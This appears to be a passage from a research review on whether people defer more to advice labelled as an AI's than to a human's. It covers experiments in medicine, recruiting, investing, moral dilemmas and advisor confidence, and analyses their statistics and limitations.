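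This time, across both specialties, doctors were more accurate when they thought the advice came from the AI. The difference was about 3 points for radiologists and 4 for the other doctors, though neither difference was statistically significant on its own. The improvement came mainly from the images without arrows, where the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. For images with arrows, the statistical model's estimates imply that the odds increased by only about 20 percent. The radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses after AI advice.

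Doctors no longer rated the human's advice higher. The paper's abstract says that they rated AI advice higher, but the difference in its regression was 0.03 points. Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice without arrows across the two experiments. Dr. Johnson's average was nearly the same both times, 5.28 and 5.26, while CHEST-AI averaged 4.96 among doctors who also saw its mistakes and 5.28 among those who did not. This would fit a tendency to judge an AI's errors more harshly than a human's. But the comparison is between different doctors two years apart, and the later experiment fell short of its planned sample in both specialties.

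Together, the X-ray experiments do not support the idea that doctors are especially likely to follow wrong advice when it is labelled as an AI's. The later experiment suggests that doctors follow advice slightly more when it has that label, but in a setting where following it could only help.

### A new colleague and a new program

Dr. Johnson's expertise might explain why doctors followed the human so readily. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) used a much less imposing human advisor. Participants played a recruiter at a car company and decided whether applicants for a management job met a list of criteria. They had at most 45 seconds for each of 16 two-page CVs, half of which met the criteria.

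Some participants saw prescreening results from Julia Schmid, a colleague who had recently joined the company as a recruiter. Others saw the same kind of advice from AI-Hire, a program the company had recently introduced. A control group received no advice. The researchers made 75 percent of the advice correct but didn't tell participants how accurate either source was. Experiment 1a tested 370 students, and Experiment 1b repeated it with 242 people working in human resources, with about three years' experience on average.

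| Share of correct decisions | Students (1a) | HR employees (1b) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Advice from the colleague | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| Advice from the AI | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Correct advice, either source | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Incorrect advice, either source | 57.6% | 55.9% |

The correctness of the advice made a difference of about 15 points in both experiments, while its source made a difference of at most 3 points. The students did slightly better with the human colleague, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant after Cecil and colleagues adjusted for factors such as attitudes to AI and work experience. The HR employees did better with the AI, but by a smaller margin.

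In the study by Cecil and colleagues, wrong advice raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points among students and about 12 among HR employees. Cecil and colleagues describe the results as overreliance on incorrect advice, and the students did agree with 42 percent of it. But most of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway, because there were only two possible answers and the control group got 32 percent of decisions wrong with no advice.

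Comparison with the control group also gives an estimate of how often advice changed a decision. The students' averages are consistent with their changing their answer in about one in seven disagreements with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. For HR employees, the rates are about 18 percent when the advice was wrong and 10 percent when it was right. These are net figures for groups, and individuals may have varied a great deal.

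Participants who received advice were right between 67 and 70 percent of the time, but they would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had copied every recommendation. They deferred too little given how accurate the advice was, although they had no easy way of knowing that. Reporting only how much performance fell when the advice was wrong can make people look gullible when they actually gave advice little weight and didn't distinguish good advice from bad.

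In a public administration study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert. Participants judged teachers and were shown a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not follow the prediction more when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the expert. In a further experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The match between the prediction and the stereotype seems to have mattered more than the source, which again made no significant difference. The researchers also tested civil servants, who did not defer more to the algorithm either.

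### Slower answers to an AI

A label could change how people examine advice without changing how often they accept it. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked for this effect by timing people's responses. In each of two experiments, 46 lay people recruited online looked at X-rays of limbs and pressed a key to agree or disagree with advice on whether a bone was broken. Each person completed one block of 196 images with AI advice and another with human advice. The human advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second.

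The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for "agree" and evidence for "disagree" build up in parallel while the person looks at the image, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. Evidence builds up faster when the image clearly supports one answer. A person with a higher threshold wants more evidence and so takes longer to answer. A person inclined to agree from the outset starts closer to the "agree" threshold. Choices and response times together show which of these features differs between the two sources.

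In the first experiment, people took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice than to other participants' advice. In the model, the delay came from a higher threshold of evidence for answering. The speed at which evidence built up did not depend on the source, which suggests that people saw the same things in the image but wanted to be surer before answering. The threshold was higher for both agreeing and disagreeing with the AI, so the extra caution did not lead to more rejections. People accepted 82 percent of correct advice and 26 percent of wrong advice, with no detectable difference between the sources.

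van Maanen and colleagues expected radiologists to widen the gap. The delay for AI advice instead shrank to 47 milliseconds, and the evidence for a higher threshold weakened. In three of the four comparisons the model put the probability that the AI's threshold was higher at between 70 and 83 percent, and in the fourth at only 31 percent. Agreement differed in one situation: when the advice correctly said that a bone was intact, people accepted it 92 percent of the time from radiologists and 88 percent from the AI.

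In the same model, the general inclination to agree was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice. Part of that inclination was sensible, since the advice was right more often than not.

These lay participants separated right advice from wrong far better than the hospital doctors did, by 56 points in the first experiment and 62 in the second. Much of this is because the researchers picked the 98 fractures that were easiest to see and gave the advice in one or two words, with no findings to make a wrong answer persuasive. They did not check whether participants believed the descriptions of the sources.

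### An ordinary test as the comparison

Doctors may follow a colleague out of respect or politeness as well as trust in the colleague's accuracy. These social motives don't apply to a laboratory instrument or a test strip, but doctors routinely act on its results, and its error rates are known. Comparing an AI with an ordinary test therefore helps to show whether people respond to AI as they do to other impersonal sources of information. If people defer to machine output in general, they should treat the AI and the test alike.

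In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) made this comparison with 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians assessed written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. A laboratory culture takes days to confirm an infection, so doctors usually rely on symptoms and a urine dipstick, a strip that detects signs of white blood cells within minutes.

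Each physician read six cases, estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result and estimated the probability again. The result came from a dipstick for one group and, for the other, from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the outcome of the laboratory culture from the patient's medical history and current dipstick result. Both groups read that their source would correctly identify 80 percent of infected patients and 60 percent of uninfected ones.

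These two numbers determine how much a result should change a doctor's estimate of the chance of infection. Suppose half of 200 patients are infected, so the doctor starts at 50 percent. The test will be positive for 80 of the infected and 40 of the uninfected, so a patient with a positive result has an 80 in 120 chance of infection, or 67 percent. It will be negative for 20 of the infected and 60 of the uninfected, so a patient with a negative result has a 20 in 80 chance, or 25 percent. A negative result should therefore lower the doctor's estimate by 25 points, while a positive result should raise it by 17.

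The physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result and 7.6 points (41 percent) less after an AI result. Huang and colleagues then compared the changes with Bayes' rule, on a scale where 1 means a result had as much influence as the rule prescribes and 0 means it had none. Dipstick results scored 1.07 when positive and 1.12 when negative, while AI results scored 0.87 when positive and 0.55 when negative. For a physician who begins at 50 percent, those scores imply the following estimates.

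| Result | Bayes' rule | After a dipstick | After the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly, if anything giving negative results slightly too much weight. They trusted the AI too little, and nearly all of the shortfall came when it indicated no infection.

Much of the average difference came from physicians who ignored the tool. About 34 percent of those with the AI barely changed their estimates in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7 percent of those with the dipstick. Among the rest, a positive AI result had as much influence as a positive dipstick, but a negative AI result still had too little. Vodrahalli and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their online tasks, where the label affected whether people responded to advice but not how much those who responded changed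 their answers.

The cases had no true diagnosis, so the experiment can't measure how often physicians follow wrong advice. Physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. If the stated accuracy is right, this distrust would lead some of their patients to take antibiotics they did not need.

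#### Why the AI result counted for less

Before seeing the cases, the physicians estimated the dipstick's accuracy at slightly below the stated figures, so they don't seem to have thought it was better than the experiment claimed. The gap between AI and dipstick was also about the same among physicians whose estimates were lower, for whom the AI should have looked like an improvement on the test they knew.

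The AI result may also have deserved less weight because it repeated information the physician already had. The tool used the patient's medical history, and each case description listed other illnesses and current prescriptions. A careful doctor would discount the overlap, but a later part of the experiment suggests that these doctors don't make that kind of correction. They saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and half of them learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Bayes' rule implies that that half's estimates should have moved about 7 points less, but they moved by practically the same amount as the others'. When the AI had already used the dipstick, adding a positive dipstick result nearly doubled the prescribing rate compared with the AI result alone.

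That mistake is overtrust in the familiar dipstick test at least as much as in the AI. More than three quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, even when the tool had already used it.

Huang and colleagues think physicians responded weakly to negative AI results because of their training. Medical students learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out this infection, but they have no such rule for a new tool. In written comments, physicians who ignored the AI tended to express general scepticism or complain that they could not see how it worked. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because individual doctors in Denmark rarely face sanctions for errors. Physicians who used the tool worked in clinics with more video and email consultations than those who ignored it, but the two groups did not differ noticeably in age, prescribing quality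 or familiarity with generative AI.

Familiarity is therefore a serious alternative to the AI label as an explanation. Professionals have used the dipstick for decades, while the AI tool was hypothetical. They might have had similar doubts about a new chemical test with the same stated accuracy, and only an experiment that includes such a test could show how much of the 41 percent is due to the AI label.

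### Whether professionals simply follow specialists

A natural explanation for the chest X-ray results is that both sources had an expert's record, so doctors treated them as they would any specialist. As this explanation predicts, doctors with less training followed more of the wrong advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's comparison with a human expert also supports it.

Other results fit the expertise explanation less well. HR employees used advice from Julia Schmid, a new recruit with no stated record, about as much as the program's. In the fracture experiments, people accepted about a quarter of the wrong advice when the human source was other participants and slightly less when it was radiologists. If expertise drove deference, the radiologists should have had more influence. Gaube and colleagues and Cecil and colleagues both suggest a simpler mechanism, in which a proposed answer directs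 attention to whatever supports it. That would happen under any label. No experiment here gave professionals the same wrong advice from a junior colleague, a specialist and an AI, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

The Danish physicians are the exception to both, since they gave equally accurate information less weight when it came from an AI. The task may partly explain this. They had committed to an estimate before they saw the result, which tends to reduce deference, and the AI gave them only a "positive" or "negative". The hospital doctors saw a diagnosis and supporting findings before recording their own view. Gaube and colleagues point out that in practice doctors usually look at a case first and ask a colleague afterwards.

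Small samples limit what the null results can show. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment made 276 judgments on wrong advice, split between the two labels, and the dermatology experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues had far fewer doctors. Samples this small can rule out a very large difference in how often doctors follow an AI and a human expert, but not a moderate one that would matter across a hospital system.

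Written cases and online images raise a different problem, which is that participants may be careless because nobody will be harmed. Huang and colleagues reply that carelessness would affect both groups and so cancel out of the comparison, and they show that physicians who prescribed more in the experiment worked in clinics that prescribe more to similar patients. This is a good defence of the cases as a measure of prescribing, but it is less convincing for the comparison between sources, because a doctor who uses dipsticks every week can easily imagine a dipstick result but not a clinically approved AI tool.

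Dr. Johnson was also only a name on a screen, so the X-ray experiments, like other experiments with unfamiliar advisors, may understate how much doctors defer to colleagues they work with. Deference to AI could also grow with use. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that radiologists who receive feedback over time reject AI information less often, though they still reject some of it.

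## Moral and investment advice: stated preferences and actual use

The radiologists who rated CHEST-AI's advice below Dr. Johnson's showed no sign of using it less. When people invest money or judge a moral dilemma, their stated opinion of an advisor also differs from how they use its advice.

### Investing with an advisor one did not choose

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, published three investment experiments in 2026 with more than 1,250 participants. They first asked people whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. Participants then studied an investment and decided how much to put in, with real money to win or lose. After seeing a recommendation from a randomly assigned advisor, they could change the amount. According to *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian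 news report on the paper, participants in all three experiments gave the AI's advice about as much weight as the human's. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose the human advisor, but the AI's advice influenced them no less.

Two of the three are probably the experiments that Musso (2023) presented on a research poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average was 56.78, a slight preference for a human. They then invested over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. The weight of advice, which Musso calculated for each round, averaged 0.43. It did not differ detectably between the AI and the human after controls for financial literacy, acceptance of AI technology and other traits.

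It is unclear from the poster whether the two groups received the same recommendations. If they did, the equal weights are evidence against a label effect. Otherwise, more persuasive advice from one source could have offset a preference for the other. The researchers also did not test whether the AI's advice was accurate or profitable, so a weight of 0.43 could be too high or too low.

A majority can prefer a human advisor without giving the human's advice noticeably more weight than an AI's, because a choice between two advisors shows which one a person ranks higher but not by how much. Suppose everyone believes that a human advisor is as accurate as they are and that an AI's error variance is 10 percent larger. They would all choose the human, but by the formula for the best weight, they should give the human's advice a weight of 0.50 and the AI's 0.48, a difference too small for most experiments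 to detect.

In Musso's experiments, people who strongly preferred one source gave its advice more weight, whichever source it was, so the differences could partly cancel out in the average. These results don't fully support the suggestion in Musso (2024), a conference abstract with the same main title as the poster, that preference and use of advice are independent. People's intentions to take advice from each source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between the sources did.

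Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular recommendation. People may also favour AI for such reasons. An article from MIT Sloan, a business school, describes research in which people consistently rated human advisors as more competent than AI at solving financial, medical and other problems, but were more likely to turn to AI when they were embarrassed because they felt it would not judge them.

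### When the advice also differs

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) found a larger gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments with 1,176 participants and real money at stake, people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their advisor, most chose the professional.

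A professional is a more demanding comparison than a fellow participant, so this is some of the better evidence that people can defer to AI more than to a qualified human. However, it does not separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the advice itself. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations, which implies that the content of the advice persuaded them. If ChatGPT's recommendations were better, people were right to follow them more often. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when participants could watch their investments' performance, which Merkle thinks distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) also reports that a chatbot steered people's choice between two funds more than human advisors with a financial incentive did.

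In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) sent some customers of a large European savings bank investment advice from an AI alone, and sent others AI advice over which a banker had the final say. Customers followed the advice more when a banker was involved, especially when the decision was riskier.

This study did not hold the message fixed either, because bankers could change the AI's recommendations, although their involvement did not make the advice worse overall. It also compared an AI alone with an AI and a banker together, so it cannot show how customers would have treated a banker working alone. From a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues concluded that customers followed the joint advice because a person's involvement gave it more emotional appeal, not because they expected it to be better. Following more of the advice left customers better off,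 so they deferred too little to the AI on its own, judged by the quality of its advice.

Roberts, in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, came closer to testing the label alone by presenting investment advice as coming from either a human or an AI. The 384 participants gave more weight to the advice labeled as human. In a subgroup analysis, this was true only of advice to invest less than they had planned. Subgroup results often fail to hold up in later studies, but if people do trust a human more only when the advice is cautious, a study that mostly uses advice to invest more could miss the label's effect.

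People are also less inclined towards AI when they only imagine the advice. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes a survey in which 3,600 people in the United States imagined getting stock market advice from human experts, an AI or both together. They generally said they would be less likely to follow the advice if they knew AI was involved, although some groups were less distrustful than others. Most of Musso and Kappes's participants also said they preferred a human, but this preference only weakly predicted how much weight they would give the AI's advice.

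In these studies, people mostly say they prefer human financial advisors, but their behaviour varies. They used human and AI advice about equally in one set of experiments, followed AI more in another and followed it less at the savings bank. Differences in the advice could explain much of this variation. The setting could too, since a bank's customers may care about their relationship with its staff in a way online participants do not.

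### Opposite answers to the same moral question

People often disagree about the right answer to a moral question, so an experimenter can't count how often they follow wrong moral advice, as one could with investments, which eventually gain or lose money. One alternative is to give different people opposite recommendations on the same question and see whether their answers diverge.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to send a runaway trolley down a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether such a sacrifice is right and got answers both for and against it.

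They then showed each of 767 American participants one of the dilemmas and one of ChatGPT's arguments. Some participants read that the argument came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a human moral advisor. The wording was otherwise the same, which isolated the effect of the label. Participants who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to find the sacrifice acceptable than those who read an argument against it, whether the argument was attributed to ChatGPT or to the human advisor.

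Randomly giving people opposite advice can reveal deference, because the two groups would give much the same answers if the advice had no influence. Suppose 60 percent of people find the sacrifice acceptable after reading the argument for it, but only 35 percent do after reading the argument against it. Here is the simplest population that would produce these figures.

| Type of person | Share | After the argument for | After the argument against |
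|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the sacrifice regardless | 35% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Rejects it regardless | 40% | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Goes along with the advice | 25% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

At least 25 percent of people in this example would answer differently depending on the advice. The true share could be higher, because some people might react against the advice and offset others who follow it. Without a third group that received no advice, the comparison can't show whether the argument for the sacrifice had more influence than the argument against it.

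Four out of five participants said that the advice had not influenced them. Many of them may have been right, because in the example above three quarters of people would give the same answer either way. Stronger evidence of misjudgment comes from what participants thought they would have answered without advice, which also tended to agree with whichever argument they had read. Since the groups were random, their original opinions should have been similar, so some participants must have misjudged what they would have thought on their own. They had not answered the question before seeing the advice, so they had no earlier answer to check against.

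This is a stronger reason to doubt self-reports than the gap between preference and behaviour in the investment experiments, because people cannot report a change of mind they are unaware of. Someone who prefers a human advisor but follows an AI may know that they are doing so.

#### Whether this is overtrust

The difference between the two groups shows that the advice influenced people, but judging whether it influenced them too much requires a benchmark for how much weight it deserved. ChatGPT's inconsistency provides one possible benchmark. If the trolley problem has a correct answer, an advisor that argues for each side half the time is right only half the time, so anyone whose own moral judgment is better than chance should give its verdict no weight. By that standard of accuracy, participants who followed the advice overtrusted it.

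But each participant saw only one argument and couldn't have known that ChatGPT had also argued the opposite, so it may have been reasonable for them to take the argument seriously. The researchers deliberately chose arguments on both sides, so the even split does not show how often ChatGPT would have given each answer to ordinary users. Some philosophers would also deny that the question has a single correct answer, which would rule out this benchmark.

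Participants may also have changed their minds because they found the argument convincing. A person can accept a good argument from a source they don't trust. Participants also responded similarly when the advice was labeled as human, so even if a few sentences of moral advice swayed them too easily, that would not show overtrust specific to AI.

### Everyday dilemmas and the reputation of the advisor

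In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested a similar effect with more ordinary conflicts. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK judged six such dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice about each. The advice always favoured the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic option for the others. A version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

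Participants answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). If the coefficients are read as simple on-off comparisons, answers were about 13 points lower after selfish advice than after altruistic advice under one label, and about 15 points lower under the other. The two-point difference between labels has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the experiment could have missed a label effect nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

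People thought less of the AI as an advisor. On average, they rated Shields's reliability at 57.6 out of 100 and ChatGPT's at 51.1, and they considered Shields more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. But their ratings of the advice itself did not differ by source. This fits Musso and Kappes's suggestion that people can hold a low opinion of AI without applying it to a particular recommendation.

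In the second study, 490 people judged a dilemma, used an unfamiliar chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again with its advice. The researchers made the chatbot helpful for some people and useless for others. The useless version advised one person whose teammates were not doing their share of a group project to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the good version's advice at 38 and the bad version's at −33. Everyone then saw one of the sensible-sounding passages from the first study, and those who had used the bad version changed their answers about as much as those who had used the good one. The average change was 18.5 points.

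Advice that people rated poorly could still change their answers. Participants in the first study rated selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and altruistic advice at 79, yet selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22 points and altruistic advice by 15. Part of this difference in effect may be due to a limit of the scale, because a person who already favours the altruistic option has little room to move further towards it.

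In the third study, the chatbot gave recommendations with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, which makes it harder to argue that people were simply persuaded by good arguments. Absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept or reject each response depending on whether it seems good enough. The second and third studies had no human advisor, though, and people may treat a colleague's brief moral opinion the same way.

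### Advice to behave dishonestly

A judgment about an imaginary laptop has no real consequences, so people may change it more easily than they would change their own conduct. Leib and colleagues (2024) tested moral advice in a task where people could lie for money. Participants rolled a die in private, reported the result, and earned more for higher numbers. The researchers could not tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average about 3.5, so a higher average is evidence of lying.

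Before reporting, participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People wrote some of the advice, and a language-generating algorithm wrote the rest. Advice encouraging dishonesty led to more lying, whether a person or the algorithm wrote it, while advice encouraging honesty did not make people more honest. Leib and colleagues told some participants where the advice came from and left others uncertain, but this made no difference to behaviour.

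The human and the algorithm wrote different texts, so comparing their influence does not isolate the effect of the source. Comparing participants who knew the source with those who did not is a cleaner test of the label. It suggests that telling people an AI wrote a text would do little to protect them from bad moral advice, at least in a task like this one.

People more likely followed the dishonest advice because it gave them an excuse to lie for profit than because they trusted it. They already knew what they had rolled, and the advisor had no information about the die. This would also explain why encouragement to be honest had no matching effect. An increase in lying after advice from an AI is therefore evidence of influence, but a poor measure of how accurate people think an AI is.

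### Why ratings cannot replace a measure of behaviour

Many studies of how people regard AI advice measure only ratings or intentions. Reis and colleagues (2024), for example, presented 2,280 people across two experiments with scenarios in which patients received medical advice. They attributed identical advice to an AI, a human physician or a physician working with an AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathic under both labels that mentioned AI, and said they would be less willing to follow it.

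Because the text was identical, this is good evidence that the label affected people's opinions. It is weak evidence about deference, because participants judged advice given to somebody else and had no decision of their own to make. Landes and colleagues also found lower ratings of an AI's reliability, but no detectable difference in how far people followed its advice. The ratings alone would have suggested that people resist moral advice from AI.

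Intentions are probably a better guide than general attitudes, since Musso found that they predicted the use of advice better than preferences did. But that finding is about differences between individuals. People who say they will follow advice may follow more of it than others do, even if a label lowers everyone's stated willingness without changing what anyone does.

In the meta-analysis summarised by the AMA, only people who had to decide whether to follow advice significantly preferred a human's. This does not fit easily with the results of Reis and colleagues, who should then have found little difference in ratings, or of Musso and Kappes, who should have found a clear difference in use. The type of advice and the stakes may matter more than whether people are evaluating advice or deciding whether to follow it.

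Ratings can also mislead when they show no difference. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short text about nutrition barely affected readers' ratings. Only about 42 percent of those shown the label reported afterwards that the text had mentioned a source. A label that people overlook can't affect their opinions or behaviour, so a study that finds no effect needs to check that participants noticed the label.

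Preferences may still affect whose advice people get. Experiments that assign advisors at random measure only how people respond to the advice they receive. If Merkle's participants had chosen their own advisors, most would not have received the recommendations they were more likely to follow. Outside the laboratory, however, people do not always choose the advisor they say they prefer. Kappes points out that younger people use AI more than older people do, despite viewing it more negatively. Cost may be one reason, since a person who would prefer a financial professional may not be able to afford one.

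## How confidence and past errors change deference to each source

Most of the experiments so far told participants little about how sure an advisor was or how often it had been wrong. In everyday use, AI and human advisors often differ in both. A chatbot may answer every question in the same assured tone, while a colleague hesitates over the hard ones. People may also have seen a program fail many times without ever checking a colleague's record. If a study doesn't control for these differences, their effects can be mistaken for an effect of the advisor being an AI.

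### Why confident advisors persuade people

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments, and a Wake Forest University news release (2001) reports that two thirds would rather have hired that advisor.

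Price and Stone found that an advisor's confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought the advisor had made. Suppose two advisors both predict that the same ten stocks will rise, one giving each stock a 70 percent chance and the other 95 percent, and seven of them rise. Both advisors were right seven times, and the first was much better calibrated, but the students might well remember the second as more accurate.

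Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. In the earlier experiments, however, students who scored higher on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, seemed more drawn to the overconfident advisor. Both findings could be right, because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily stop to question a first impression.

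### When people can check an advisor's accuracy

Confidence is often a useful clue, because people tend to be surer when they know more. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied a fictional human advisor's confidence and accuracy independently to see what happens when it isn't. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by dividing their confidence among 14 ten-pound ranges. They then saw which range the advisor favoured and how sure the advisor was, and could revise their answer. Confident advisors were about 95 percent sure and hesitant ones about 30 percent.

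In the second of two studies, 377 participants judged five photographs with an advisor who was right every time or wrong every time. Some received free feedback on the advisor's accuracy after each photograph, some received none, and others could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they earned for accurate estimates.

| Feedback on the advisor | Weight given to confident advisors | Weight given to hesitant advisors |
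|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Without feedback, participants came close to adopting the confident advisors' answers, and it made no detectable difference whether those answers were right. They trusted the confident but inaccurate advisors more than their accuracy warranted. Their deference was still reasonable given the evidence they had, because they had read that the advisor had seen a full-body photograph. Even the hesitant advisors, who were 30 percent sure of one range, were making a fairly strong claim, since a random choice among the 14 ranges would be right about 7 percent of the time.

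Free feedback led participants to give more weight to accurate advisors (0.82) than to inaccurate ones (0.53). The remaining gap between confident and hesitant advisors was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first study, which also gave free feedback, 184 participants gave hesitant advisors slightly more weight than confident ones, but this difference was also within the range of chance.

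The formula Sah and colleagues used to calculate the weight people gave to advice ignores direction, so it counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it. The weight of 0.53 for a human advisor who is wrong every time is therefore not clear evidence of serious overtrust, because some participants may have been moving away from an advisor they had learned to distrust.

Once participants knew how accurate the advisors were, confidence also affected the advisors' credibility. In the first study, confidence raised an accurate advisor's rating from 3.67 to 4.00 out of 5 but lowered an inaccurate advisor's from 2.84 to 2.23. Sah and colleagues cite similar results from studies of hypothetical eyewitnesses, in which an error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. They suspect that people kept favouring overconfident advisors in the stock experiments because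 accuracy was harder to assess.

People also checked confident advisors less. When feedback cost a ticket, participants bought it for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs with a confident advisor and 1.58 with a hesitant one. Those who bought none gave confident advisors about twice as much weight as hesitant ones, 0.83 compared with 0.42. Those who bought some gave the two almost the same weight. Because participants chose whether to buy feedback, those who did may already have been less impressed by confidence.

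### Confidence and silence in AI advice

Language models can seem sure of an answer without stating a numerical confidence level. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers without making the answers more accurate. The study measured how explanations affect perceived accuracy but had no human advisor for comparison, and people might give a colleague's long explanation the same undeserved credit.

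Better information about an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles along with an AI's recommendations and confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores made people's decisions 20 percent more accurate.

An AI can also signal uncertainty by withholding advice. In the abstention study by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before and after seeing an AI's response. One group read that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and for this group the AI answered "No advice available" on two tasks. The other group received advice every time. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two tasks, where the AI advised both groups in the same way.

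| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent of participants | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

People who consider themselves expert may take an advisor more seriously if it sometimes stays silent, because they assume it is surer when it does speak. If so, their assumption was wrong here, since the researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain. Wolczynski and colleagues favour a different explanation, that self-rated experts tire of reconciling advice with their own judgment and abstention gives them a rest. The fall among everyone else was too small to distinguish from chance.

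A third possible explanation is that the self-rated experts in the group that always received advice may have been annoyed by being contradicted more often. On the two tasks where the AI would have abstained, it recommended that everyone in this group switch to a different option, even if they had already chosen well.

Switching more often also didn't always improve people's choices. Each task had two equally good options, and on the final tasks the AI steered people who had picked one of them to the other, so they gained nothing by following it. The study also had no human advisor, so it can't show whether abstention works differently for AI. A financial advisor who sometimes declined to give an opinion might gain influence in the same way.

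#### Confidence in oneself

How much people defer also depends on how sure they are of themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. In the first study, 200 participants could request advice that ChatGPT had written in advance. They were more likely to request it when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. In the second study, a random subset of the 300 participants received the advice, which increased their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

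That extra confidence was not fully deserved. The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice, and people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step. This is a realistic way for AI advice to fail, because an omission is harder to spot than a false statement. But an omission would be just as hard to spot in a colleague's plan, and the study did not test whether people would check that plan more carefully.

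The photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues is better evidence that the source itself has an effect, because the same advice raised people's confidence more when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

### A confident AI compared with a hesitant person

Suppose a researcher compares an AI that is 95 percent sure with a person who is 30 percent sure. If people respond to confidence as they did without feedback in the experiment by Sah and colleagues, they will give the AI's advice a weight of 0.93 and the person's 0.60, even if the AI label has no effect. The researcher might conclude from this gap of 0.33 that people trust AI more. The gap is more than twice the 0.15 that the algorithm label added in the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues. Few real advisors differ this much in confidence, but a much smaller difference could still be mistaken for a label effect.

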